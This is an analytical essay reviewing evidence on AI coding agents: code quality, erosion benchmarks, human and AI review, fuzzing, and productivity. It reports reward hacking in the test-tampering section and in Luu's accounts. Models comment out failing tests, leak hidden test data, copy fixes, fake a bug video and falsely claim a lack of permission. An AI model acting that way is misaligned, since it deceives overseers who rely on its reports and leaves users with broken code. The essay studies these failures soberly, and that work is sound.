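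This supports Hotz's view that work that looks finished often isn't, but not his view that agents can't finish it. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could solve many of the problems. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

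The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out before Hotz began his trials, and the results are little basis for guessing what changed after that model. Test scores rose almost 10 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, but when METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

Newer benchmarks are designed to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. Senior SWE-bench, from the AI data company Snorkel AI, reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" rate, which also accounts for design and a judge's score for taste. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gave these results in early July. The last column divides the tasteful rate by the basic one.

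| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

A company that chose its agent by test results alone would have picked GPT-5.5, the agent whose code it would most often have to send back.

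Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shared the lead by the end of July. Each had solved 33 tasks tastefully, but they had only 13 of those tasks in common. Together they solved 55 different tasks tastefully. Someone who ran all three and could always recognise a good solution would therefore get two-thirds more finished work than from any one of them, but would have to do the careful reading that the agents were supposed to save.

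The best tasteful rate in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* has since risen to 39.3 per cent, for Opus 5.5, from the July leaders' 34.7. GPT-6 Astra has 36.8. These figures can't be compared with the table above, because Snorkel AI revised the results during July, and Opus 4.8 rose from 25.0 to 30.5 per cent though the model hadn't changed. Agents have improved by this standard since the summer, but the best of them still falls short on about six tasks in ten.

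Cognition, which sells the agent Devin, set a similar standard in June. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what "mergeable" meant in their own projects. Cognition found that even the most capable models of the time struggled.

### Making agents extend their own code

Zechner warned about what happens after many changes, when an agent has to build on its own earlier decisions. A maintainer's judgment of a single change doesn't test this. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that does, with 36 problems divided into 196 steps, or checkpoints.

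In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint requires only simple searches of Python files. The second adds two languages, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the program at the start will have to rewrite much of it twice.

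At each checkpoint the agent receives the new requirements and the code it wrote last time, but not the earlier conversation. It decides how to organise the program and never sees the tests. A checkpoint counts as a strict pass only if the program passes every test from that checkpoint and all earlier ones. Orlanski and colleagues also report whether the program passes all the new tests at that checkpoint, and whether it passes the core tests, which cover behaviour that the instructions explicitly state or show.

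They tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the leading models when Hotz published his post. None solved a single problem from beginning to end. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same benchmark, which the company helps to fund, had added several newer models by late November:

| Model and effort setting | Strict passes | All new tests | Core tests | Erosion |
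|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |

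Anthropic's models have improved a good deal since May, but the best strict score has risen only from 29 of the 196 checkpoints, by GPT-5.5, to 32, by GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The leaderboard does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, two of the models that changed Hotz's mind.

The strict scores make the code sound worse than it is. A program with an independent 98 per cent chance of passing each of 100 tests at a checkpoint would pass all of them only 13 per cent of the time. A single early mistake can also make the program fail every later checkpoint, and the agent has to guess at unstated cases that a programmer could ask a customer about. Orlanski and colleagues did not report how often people pass the same checkpoints, so it is unclear how far 16 per cent is from a good engineer's score. The core tests are closer to what a user would notice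 first, and the newest models pass them about 70 per cent of the time.

The erosion column measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions (named blocks of code) that are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function, so that each extra "if" adds one. Every function then gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

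Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with complexity above 10. For example, a shop program might have one checkout function of 100 lines and complexity 12, for a mass of 120, and ten small functions of 16 lines and complexity 2, for a mass of 8 each. Its erosion would be 120 ÷ 200, or 0.60. An agent could add gift cards in two ways that look the same to customers. If it puts the new rules in the checkout function, which grows to 121 lines and complexity 14, erosion rises to 0.66. If it writes a separate function of 16 lines and complexity 3, erosion falls to 0.57.

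Agents usually took the first course. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs. In one, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of writing one small helper function.

The share of runs that passed the core tests fell from 64.6 per cent at the first checkpoint to 35.5 per cent at the last, while the cost of each checkpoint more than doubled. This looks very much like the quick start and endless finish that Hotz described. But the later requirements may also be harder in themselves, and the benchmark does not include a run that starts the last checkpoint with clean code, which would show how much of the decline came from the agent's own messy code.

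For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-run Python projects on GitHub. The projects' average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, averaged 0.19 for the human projects and 0.44 for the agents.

Much of that difference depends on the instructions agents receive. The standard prompt told them only to solve the problem and keep track of the other software the program needed. When the researchers added a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But strict passes also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent, and in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Tidier code that fails more often fits Hotz's warning about appearances, though this result comes from one model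 and one prompt.

More computing effort had a similar effect on Opus 5.5. At its highest setting, the model wrote code that was much less eroded than at medium, but it had slightly fewer passes and cost $4.17 a checkpoint, up from $0.99.

Neither measure shows directly that a program is hard to maintain. Erosion counts a function with a complexity of 11 as a problem, but not one with a complexity of 10. On the current leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is 0.16, but a separate column shows wasteful patterns on 83 per cent of its lines, which is impossible if both figures use the same rules. The model's apparent advantage over the human average in verbosity may therefore mean little.

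### HumanLayer's failed experiment

Dex Horthy's company, HumanLayer, ran a looser version of this test on its own software. In September the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* reported that HumanLayer had let agents build a product for three or four months with little supervision. The team deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. The agents produced 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, including an "insanely complicated state machine" in which four programs passed messages to one another by several routes. HumanLayer gave up on the entire codebase.

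Horthy attributes this to agents copying patterns from the code around them, so that one bad decision makes the next more likely. If he is right, the quality of an agent's later work depends on the quality of its early work, and a person who cleans up the code in the first week prevents more problems than one who starts in the third month.

Horthy has a commercial interest in this conclusion because HumanLayer sells software for teams that want to use agents on large codebases while keeping control of the design. But the story also reflects badly on his own company's judgement, which makes it easier to believe. The experiment had no comparison team building the same product with closer supervision, and few companies would knowingly leave bad code alone for months. It shows that neglected agents can ruin a codebase quickly, but it doesn't show that agents usually do.

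In August Horthy also ran newer models on six of SlopCodeBench's problems. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints, and two runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3 passed 8 and 7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher here than on the full benchmark, where it scored 14 per cent, probably because of the selection of problems. Snorkel AI rates four of the six as easy, compared with 12 of the full 36. The software company Tabbit's summary of the trial, *SlopCodeBench* (2026), adds that Horthy ran each model only once and thought the rules for spotting slop might be too aggressive.

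### When other people change the code

The most direct test of whether code is hard to change is to have people change it. When developers did this for *Echoes of AI*, using AI to write the original code made no significant difference to how long they took, and one subgroup showed a small sign of healthier code afterwards. The paper suggests that skill with an assistant may even benefit colleagues who later work on the code without one.

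*Echoes of AI* and SlopCodeBench tested different situations, which may be why their results seem to conflict. In *Echoes of AI*, a person was in charge of the first version, and someone else changed it once. In SlopCodeBench, nobody corrected the agent, and the code kept getting worse over as many as eight rounds. A supervised assistant may not make the next change measurably harder, even if an agent left alone for months produces messy code.

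The assistants were also early ones. According to the paper, those available when it appeared in July 2025 were already far more capable than the ones it had studied half a year before. Stronger models could have improved the result by writing better code, or worsened it by letting people hand over more of the work without understanding it, which the paper calls "cognitive debt". A useful next experiment would time programmers as they add the same feature to the final code from SlopCodeBench runs, some with high erosion and some with low. It would also show whether erosion measures anything that matters to programmers.

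### Test tampering

All of these studies assume that a passing test at least shows that the program did what the test required. That assumption fails in Hotz's example, where a model comments out a failing test. The test is still in the file, but the computer skips it, so the test run no longer reports a failure.

Such cases are hard to count because honest and dishonest passes get the same score. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by using coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so any model that passes must have cheated. In the online shop, for instance, the instructions might let customers combine two different discount codes while a test requires the program to refuse the second. A good programmer would report the contradiction. Leading models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally did so more.

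Impossible tasks probably exaggerate how often models cheat in everyday work, where a model can usually pass the tests by doing the job. But the finding that stronger models cheat more gives reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem by themselves.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can teach a model to tamper with tests even if nobody intends it. Suppose a model attempts an easy task 100 times during training, solves it honestly 60 times and tampers with the test once. Only one of the 61 rewarded attempts is dishonest, so training mostly strengthens honest work. On a very hard task, the same model might solve the problem once and tamper once, so half the reward would go to tampering. Tampering also carries over better from task to task. The fix for one difficult bug may be useless for the next, whereas switching off a test works nearly everywhere. If the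 reward depends only on test results, a false statement in the model's final report does not reduce it.

Hidden tests make tampering harder but don't always prevent it. In June METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer. METR cautions that a test's instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

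The problem persisted in the later models on Senior SWE-bench. Snorkel AI found agents copying fixes from newer published versions of the software they were supposed to repair, and removed five tasks from the score. This kind of cheating matters less outside a benchmark, because an employer may be happy for an agent to find an official fix that already exists. An employer has no such reason to accept an agent switching off a test and reporting success.

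### How capable the newest agents are

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how good agents have become. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Tabbit's account of METR's results, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

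METR published its latest results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The paper covers work that could speed up AI research, of which programming is a large part. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would roughly triple in the six months between Hotz's post in May and his change of mind in November.

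The speed at which agents are improving is more certain than their level. METR times people on the same tasks, but nobody has completed some of the hardest ones, so their lengths are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but an error as large as the usual difference in speed between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could actually be 17 hours or 92.

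An agent with a week-long horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so it can't necessarily replace an engineer for a week either. Most of those tasks have answers that a computer can check, but METR's update included some that don't. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is programming, but both need the kind of judgement needed to decide whether a program is well designed.

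The same gap appears in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and compared the results with what Epoch AI expects of an employee. None met that standard, including the two models in the title, which Hotz had praised as better programmers than himself. The tasks were not a direct test of programming, since Epoch AI is not a software company, but Hotz had used much the same standard in May when he compared agents with the engineers at companies where he had worked.

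## Can reviewers and tools catch the errors?

An agent that is worse than a good engineer can still be safe to use if somebody catches its mistakes before users do. In May, Hotz thought catching them was getting harder because they were starting to look like good code. Several recent studies measure how people check AI-written code, though none was designed to test his claim.

### How many faults people find

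The most direct evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people each used a coding agent on six small Python tasks. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, so everyone could see that something was wrong. In the remaining two it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The participants knew the checks covered only basic behaviour.

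They fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the fault and 5.8 when they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so these figures don't prove that they would have found more faults by looking longer.

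Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when the agent had written a correct program in between.

These results fit Hotz's worry about weak programmers in large companies. However, the researchers planted the faults, and the share people fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so the 39 per cent figure can't be applied to the errors real agents make. The experiment also didn't have anyone check a colleague's code for comparison. Ordinary code review was never very good at finding bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper on agentic review, cites a finding that only 15 per cent of reviewers'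 comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect.

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code doesn't clearly help. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they read code by human programmers, some of it falsely labelled as LLM-generated. The practitioners spent longer looking at the labelled parts, up to 60 per cent longer where the code was complex. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults the practitioners found.

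Reading the code is also only part of a review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and asked them to rank eight review activities from most to least time-consuming. Running the code moved up from an average rank of 6.0 for human-written pull requests to 4.9 for AI-written ones.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 engineers at Microsoft reviewed the same four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, perhaps because 98 per cent of the engineers used it too. But they rated the same code as slightly better, more readable and more secure when it supposedly came from a principal engineer instead of a junior one.

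This partly supports Hotz's point about appearances, since the engineers judged code partly by something unrelated to the code. But none of these experiments varied how tidy the code was, so they don't show whether tidiness itself makes reviewers careless.

### What happens when there is too much to review

The evidence that volume reduces scrutiny is stronger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before and approved twice as many without comment.

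By the escaped-defect formula, more changes and thinner review should let more errors through unless agents make fewer of them. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. AI reviewers may have compensated for the thinner review, since they now covered 84 per cent of pull requests, up from 19. He and his colleagues also warn that many defects never lead to a reversal, so the company may not have noticed the damage.

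Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not the change showed signs of AI use. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. An increase that large would cut the number of comments per line by about 65 per cent if reviewers wrote the same number of comments in total. Each line is therefore getting less attention, even if reviewers are working as hard as before.

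Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61 per cent of agents' pull requests on GitHub got no review. This reflects the projects more than the agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, a person took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the agents' and 31 per cent of the humans'. The content of the reviews differed more. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI, compared with 2 per cent on human work.

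Hotz's claim that errors are getting harder to see is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies compares how hard errors are to find across generations of models. A proper test would give similar reviewers the natural mistakes of models from early 2025, early 2026 and late 2026, and compare the share they caught.

The available data on errors that get past review are mildly reassuring. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them. In every quarter of the projects' development, merged pull requests from agents were less likely than human ones to contain such a change, though the difference was statistically significant in only one quarter. This could mean that agents made fewer errors or that reviewers caught more of them.

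### Dan Luu's case for testing instead of review

If people can't keep up with the checking, machines could do it. Luu argues for this despite having seen an agent fake a video of a bug. Codex had also falsely reported that it lacked permission to film the real program.

Luu responded by making agents check their own claims rather than by reading their code more closely. When Luu asked agents to explain when a bug had appeared, about half their explanations were completely wrong, even after several rounds of analysis. Making them run code to check each explanation removed most of the wrong ones. The fake video shows the limit of this method, because that agent had chosen the environment where it ran the code. A person, or software that the agent can't alter, has to control that environment.

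Luu's confidence in testing comes from working at Centaur, a small company that designed processors and competed with Intel. When Luu left in 2013, it had roughly 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests constantly. About 80 per cent of the machines generated new tests at random, and the rest repeated old ones that had found bugs. Running all the old tests took three months, so engineers ran a ten-minute selection before submitting a change.

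Nobody at Centaur reviewed code unless an engineer wanted a second opinion on something tricky. Even so, the company shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu estimates that typical software companies ship bugs perhaps a thousand times as often per person. By that estimate, managers who reject unreviewed code as too risky are defending a process that already lets many bugs through.

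As an experiment, a group at Centaur once read all the code and, as Luu remembers it, found only a handful of bugs. Tests had already removed most of the bugs, which weakens this evidence against review. Centaur also spent an estimated 55 per cent of its effort on testing, which few software companies would accept. Luu says the same approach has since worked on every kind of software that people said it couldn't handle, but he gives no bug rates for those projects.

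### How fuzzing works

Centaur's random tests were a form of fuzzing, which means feeding a program generated inputs until it breaks. The online shop's handwritten test tries a single order with two codes. A fuzzer would create thousands of orders with random prices and codes, and check that each one follows a rule, such as that the total is never below zero. It would soon try codes worth $10 and $20 on a $15 order and get a total of −$15, so the shop would owe the customer money. A programmer would still have to think of the rule.

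A crash is a fault in almost any program, so fuzzers such as AFL can look for crashes without a description of what the program should do. The security company 8kSec explains that when an input reaches a new part of the program, modern fuzzers keep it and alter it further, rather than relying on chance alone.

A fuzzer can save a lot of work by detecting when part of its guess is right. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't start with "SHOP", and checks the letters one at a time. Four random bytes have about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. A fuzzer that detects each correct letter in turn needs an average of 256 guesses per letter, or about 1,000 in all.

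In Luu's trials, fuzzing usually found more bugs, faster and with fewer false alarms, than asking Codex or Claude to look for them. An agent can also write the fuzzer, and on most projects such a fuzzer finds real bugs within minutes. But Luu finds that it also misses basic cases that a person would include even in a hurry, and that it works well only if someone who knows what to vary directs it.

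Ordinary tests written by models are no better. Em Chu, a compiler engineer, told Luu that models seem to aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that AI-written tests may run and pass but are worse than human-written ones at catching faults. Hotz's complaint about code that only looks finished therefore applies to the tests too.

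### AFL against the language models

Hotz's remark that AFL had found more bugs than LLMs was well supported as a claim about historical totals. Google (2024) reported that OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source software, had found more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years. Only 26 of them came from AI-written fuzz targets, the code that connects a fuzzer to the program it tests. OSS-Fuzz uses several fuzzers, so AFL didn't find all of these vulnerabilities, but LLMs were clearly far behind at that point.

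By late 2026 LLMs had a much stronger record of finding errors. The developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said in February that the project had fixed more than 100 problems found by AI tools, according to *Vibe Coding*. Older code-scanning tools could not look for some of these kinds of problems. He added that people still had to sort and fix what the AI tools found.

On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) called the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far.

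Human researchers also took part in this work. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), OpenAI said that the security firm Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the flaws. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* adds that the researchers started from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers and turned it into working attacks in two weeks. Part of the achievement was therefore working out how dangerous a known bug was, which a fuzzer's crash report does not establish.

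The number of bugs is also a poor way to compare the methods, since one flaw in software as common as PHP can matter more than thousands of minor crashes. Hotz could still be right about the total, because nobody seems to have counted the bugs found by each method in the same way. But even if he is right, the total doesn't support his suggestion that LLMs are an unimpressive way to find bugs.

The comparison is also becoming less meaningful as people combine the two. In *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest for automated security tools, found that a leading Java fuzzer couldn't reach the hardest flaws just by running on more machines. Those flaws needed carefully structured inputs that random changes were very unlikely to produce, so the team added LLM agents to the fuzzer.

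More bug reports are useful only if most are true. According to Luu, Anthropic sent a company bug reports from its Mythos model, and an engineer there spent a day sorting the real vulnerabilities from a lot of slop. Luu used a model that was probably weaker but had independent agents recheck each alleged bug, and knew of no false reports from that setup.

### AI review and formal proof

AI can also review each change before it reaches users. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewing agent was not told that there was a bug, and the bug counted as found only if one of the agent's top five comments described it.

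| Bugs in the test | Share found by the best agent, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge | 79.6% |
| Bugs that people discovered after the merge | 64.2% |
| All bugs | 71.9% |

Five months earlier, the best score on all the bugs was 47.7 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. So AI reviewers are quickly getting better at finding a fixed set of errors, though it is unclear whether agents' errors are getting harder for people to see.

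The middle row matters most because the original reviewers had missed every one of those bugs. In the earlier example from the discussion of statistical models, 12 defects escaped from 300 agent-written changes. An AI reviewer that caught 64 per cent of those would leave about four, a big improvement but still twice the two that escaped before the team used agents.

The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the program. On another 800 pull requests, from one large company's private code, scores dropped by as much as 25.5 per cent, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Some agents also relied on misleading comments in the code. The best agent spent only about a tenth of its steps running code, although Luu's experience suggests that running code is the better way to expose a false explanation.

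The test did not penalise false alarms, so it can't show how much time an AI reviewer would save. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

*PROBE* (2026) found that project maintainers mostly catch and fix observable failures, while agents more often report subtle logical errors, the kind Hotz was worried about. Most of the agents' extra findings appeared to be real, but a panel of AI agents made that judgment, so it needs a human check.

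Formal verification is stricter than fuzzing or review. A programmer writes an exact specification, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A fuzzer that tries a million orders without getting a negative total has tested only those million, while a proof covers every possible order.

CompCert, a compiler for the C language, has such a proof for most of its translation steps. By 2011, researchers at the University of Utah had used a fuzzer to find hundreds of bugs in other compilers. After testing CompCert for about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations in the parts the proof covered.

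A compiler suits this method because the programming language already has a precise definition. Most ordinary software starts as a request in English, which, as Hotz complained in 2025, has no such definition. To verify the shop's checkout, someone would first have to specify exactly how discounts, refunds, taxes and simultaneous clicks should work together. CompCert's record is good evidence of how well proof can work, but it doesn't show how much it would cost a company to apply proof to a shop.

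### Rules that nobody wrote down

All of these tools depend on someone knowing what the program should do. Suppose the shop's owner wants each customer to use a discount code only once a month, but never tells anybody. No fuzzer will report a second use in the same month as a fault, and code that allows it could still pass a formal proof.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on this kind of error. Claude found all five textbook bugs in a set of small functions every time. The next set of functions broke profession-specific rules that a reviewer could not learn from the code. In one, an aircraft needed maintenance when it reached a limit on either flying hours or flight cycles, but the program waited until it had reached both. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was. The experiments were tiny,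 but they show how a competent reviewer can approve a program that does the wrong thing.

Companies can also learn the missing rules from customers' complaints, which Luu recommends using to improve the tests. But complaints come only after errors have affected users, and when Luu compared major incidents with support tickets, there were typically about 200 affected users for every ticket.

Alex Ewerlöf (2026), an engineer who builds AI tools, argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that people still have to understand the code, because nobody can be responsible for a system they don't understand, or fix it when the AI fails. He makes exceptions for prototypes, personal software and throwaway automation, where mistakes do little harm. Hotz accepted similar uses in May.

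Ewerlöf's argument is strongest if people who stop reading code also lose the ability to specify and check it. So far the evidence for this is mostly programmers' own reports. In *Notes from the AI Coding Transition* on emschwartz.me, one developer describes "atrophying skills, and understanding less while shipping more". An interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said their own coding was getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. Neither account measures a loss of skill, but advanced programmers in that study fixed over three times the share of hidden faults that beginners did, so programmers who did lose skill would probably fix fewer faults.

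Luu has used fuzzing to find bugs in projects without understanding the code or the field, but expects to leave gaps when doing so and thinks agents help experts more than non-experts. Centaur's engineers could do without routine review, but they had designed the processors themselves, and half of them were specialists in testing. A team that has never read its agents' code would lack that knowledge, so Centaur's experience doesn't show whether such a team could do without review too.

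## What happens in real codebases and companies

Hotz's forecast is about what agents do to organisations over years, and no experiment has run long enough to test it. The nearest evidence is the records of projects and companies that have already adopted agents. These adopters are not a random sample, since a team may start using an agent because it is busy or about to launch a product, in which case its output would have risen anyway. The reliability of a study of these records therefore depends on its comparison group.

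### From lines of code to released software

In July, Hotz asked where to find all the new software that agents should have produced. The most detailed answer had come out in May. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with Microsoft's private records of who used its Copilot tools.

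The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, and compared how the output of the two changed over the next 30 weeks. Going back a year kept people who were using AI without leaving any public trace out of the comparison group. People might also simply take up new tools when they are busy, so the economists ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro soon returned to their usual activity. Users of Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on any machine, settled at 23 per cent more commits, compared with 109 per cent more for users of supervised coding agents, so busyness can explain only a small part of the rise.

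The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of output before it. A supervised agent edits code while the developer watches, and an autonomous one works alone and returns a pull request. A release is a packaged version of a program with its own version number.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
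| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Press reports reduced this to 17 times as much code and 30 per cent more software. The 30 per cent adds a 10 per cent rise in releases among people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to a 20 per cent rise among people who adopted supervised agents in 2025, and no group of developers released 30 per cent more. The 20 per cent matters more for Hotz's argument. It varies by tool, from 29 per cent for users of Claude Code to roughly zero for users of OpenAI's Codex. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may have attracted more sophisticated programmers.

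Most of the gain disappears early. Some of the extra lines are probably just wordier code, which needn't mean any extra work gets done. The economists put the rest down mainly to people. Somebody has to decide what to build, check the code, fit it together with everything else and judge when it is ready, and an agent that writes faster doesn't speed up those jobs. They describe this with a formula for how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next. If output at one stage grows to *G* times its old level and people put in the same effort as before, output at the next stage grows to

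(0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times its old level. The numbers come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. Doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 43 per cent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by only 59 per cent. No amount of code can push it higher than that. After five such steps, even unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9 per cent.

Supervised agents have already beaten that ceiling, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The model's makers admit it is very simplified, but it explains how an agent can be extremely fast and still change little for a company. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical jobs that people have to finish because AI isn't good at them. That sounds a lot like Hotz's complaint about the finishing touches.

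The release figures probably miss some successes, because they include only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool. Someone who finished a first program with an agent's help would not be included.

App store data are more direct evidence on Hotz's question. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025. By April 2026 the number was about 100,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. But few people use the new software. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores where the economists could measure it. On iPhones, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent during 2025.

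Some of the extra apps may still have succeeded. If the number of new apps doubles from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share that gets ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 per cent, the number that gets ten ratings still rises from 8,400 to 11,200. Users also have limited time, so they may be overlooking good new apps among the many released. More importantly for Hotz's forecast, app stores don't include the software that large companies write for their own use.

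The study does support the programmers who said that agents improved suddenly in late 2025. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits was fairly flat until Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, then rose sharply. Willison and Karpathy had described much the same change from their own experience. But the data cover only a few weeks after that release, and commit counts don't measure the quality of the code.

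### Does the code get worse?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied code quality in projects before and after they adopted an agent. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in these projects with the change in similar projects that did not adopt one. Suppose an automatic checker gives 100 warnings about a project before it adopts an agent and 150 afterwards, while warnings about similar projects rise from 100 to 115. The estimated effect of the agent is the rise from 115 to 150, or about 30 per cent. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the groups were changing in the same way before adoption.

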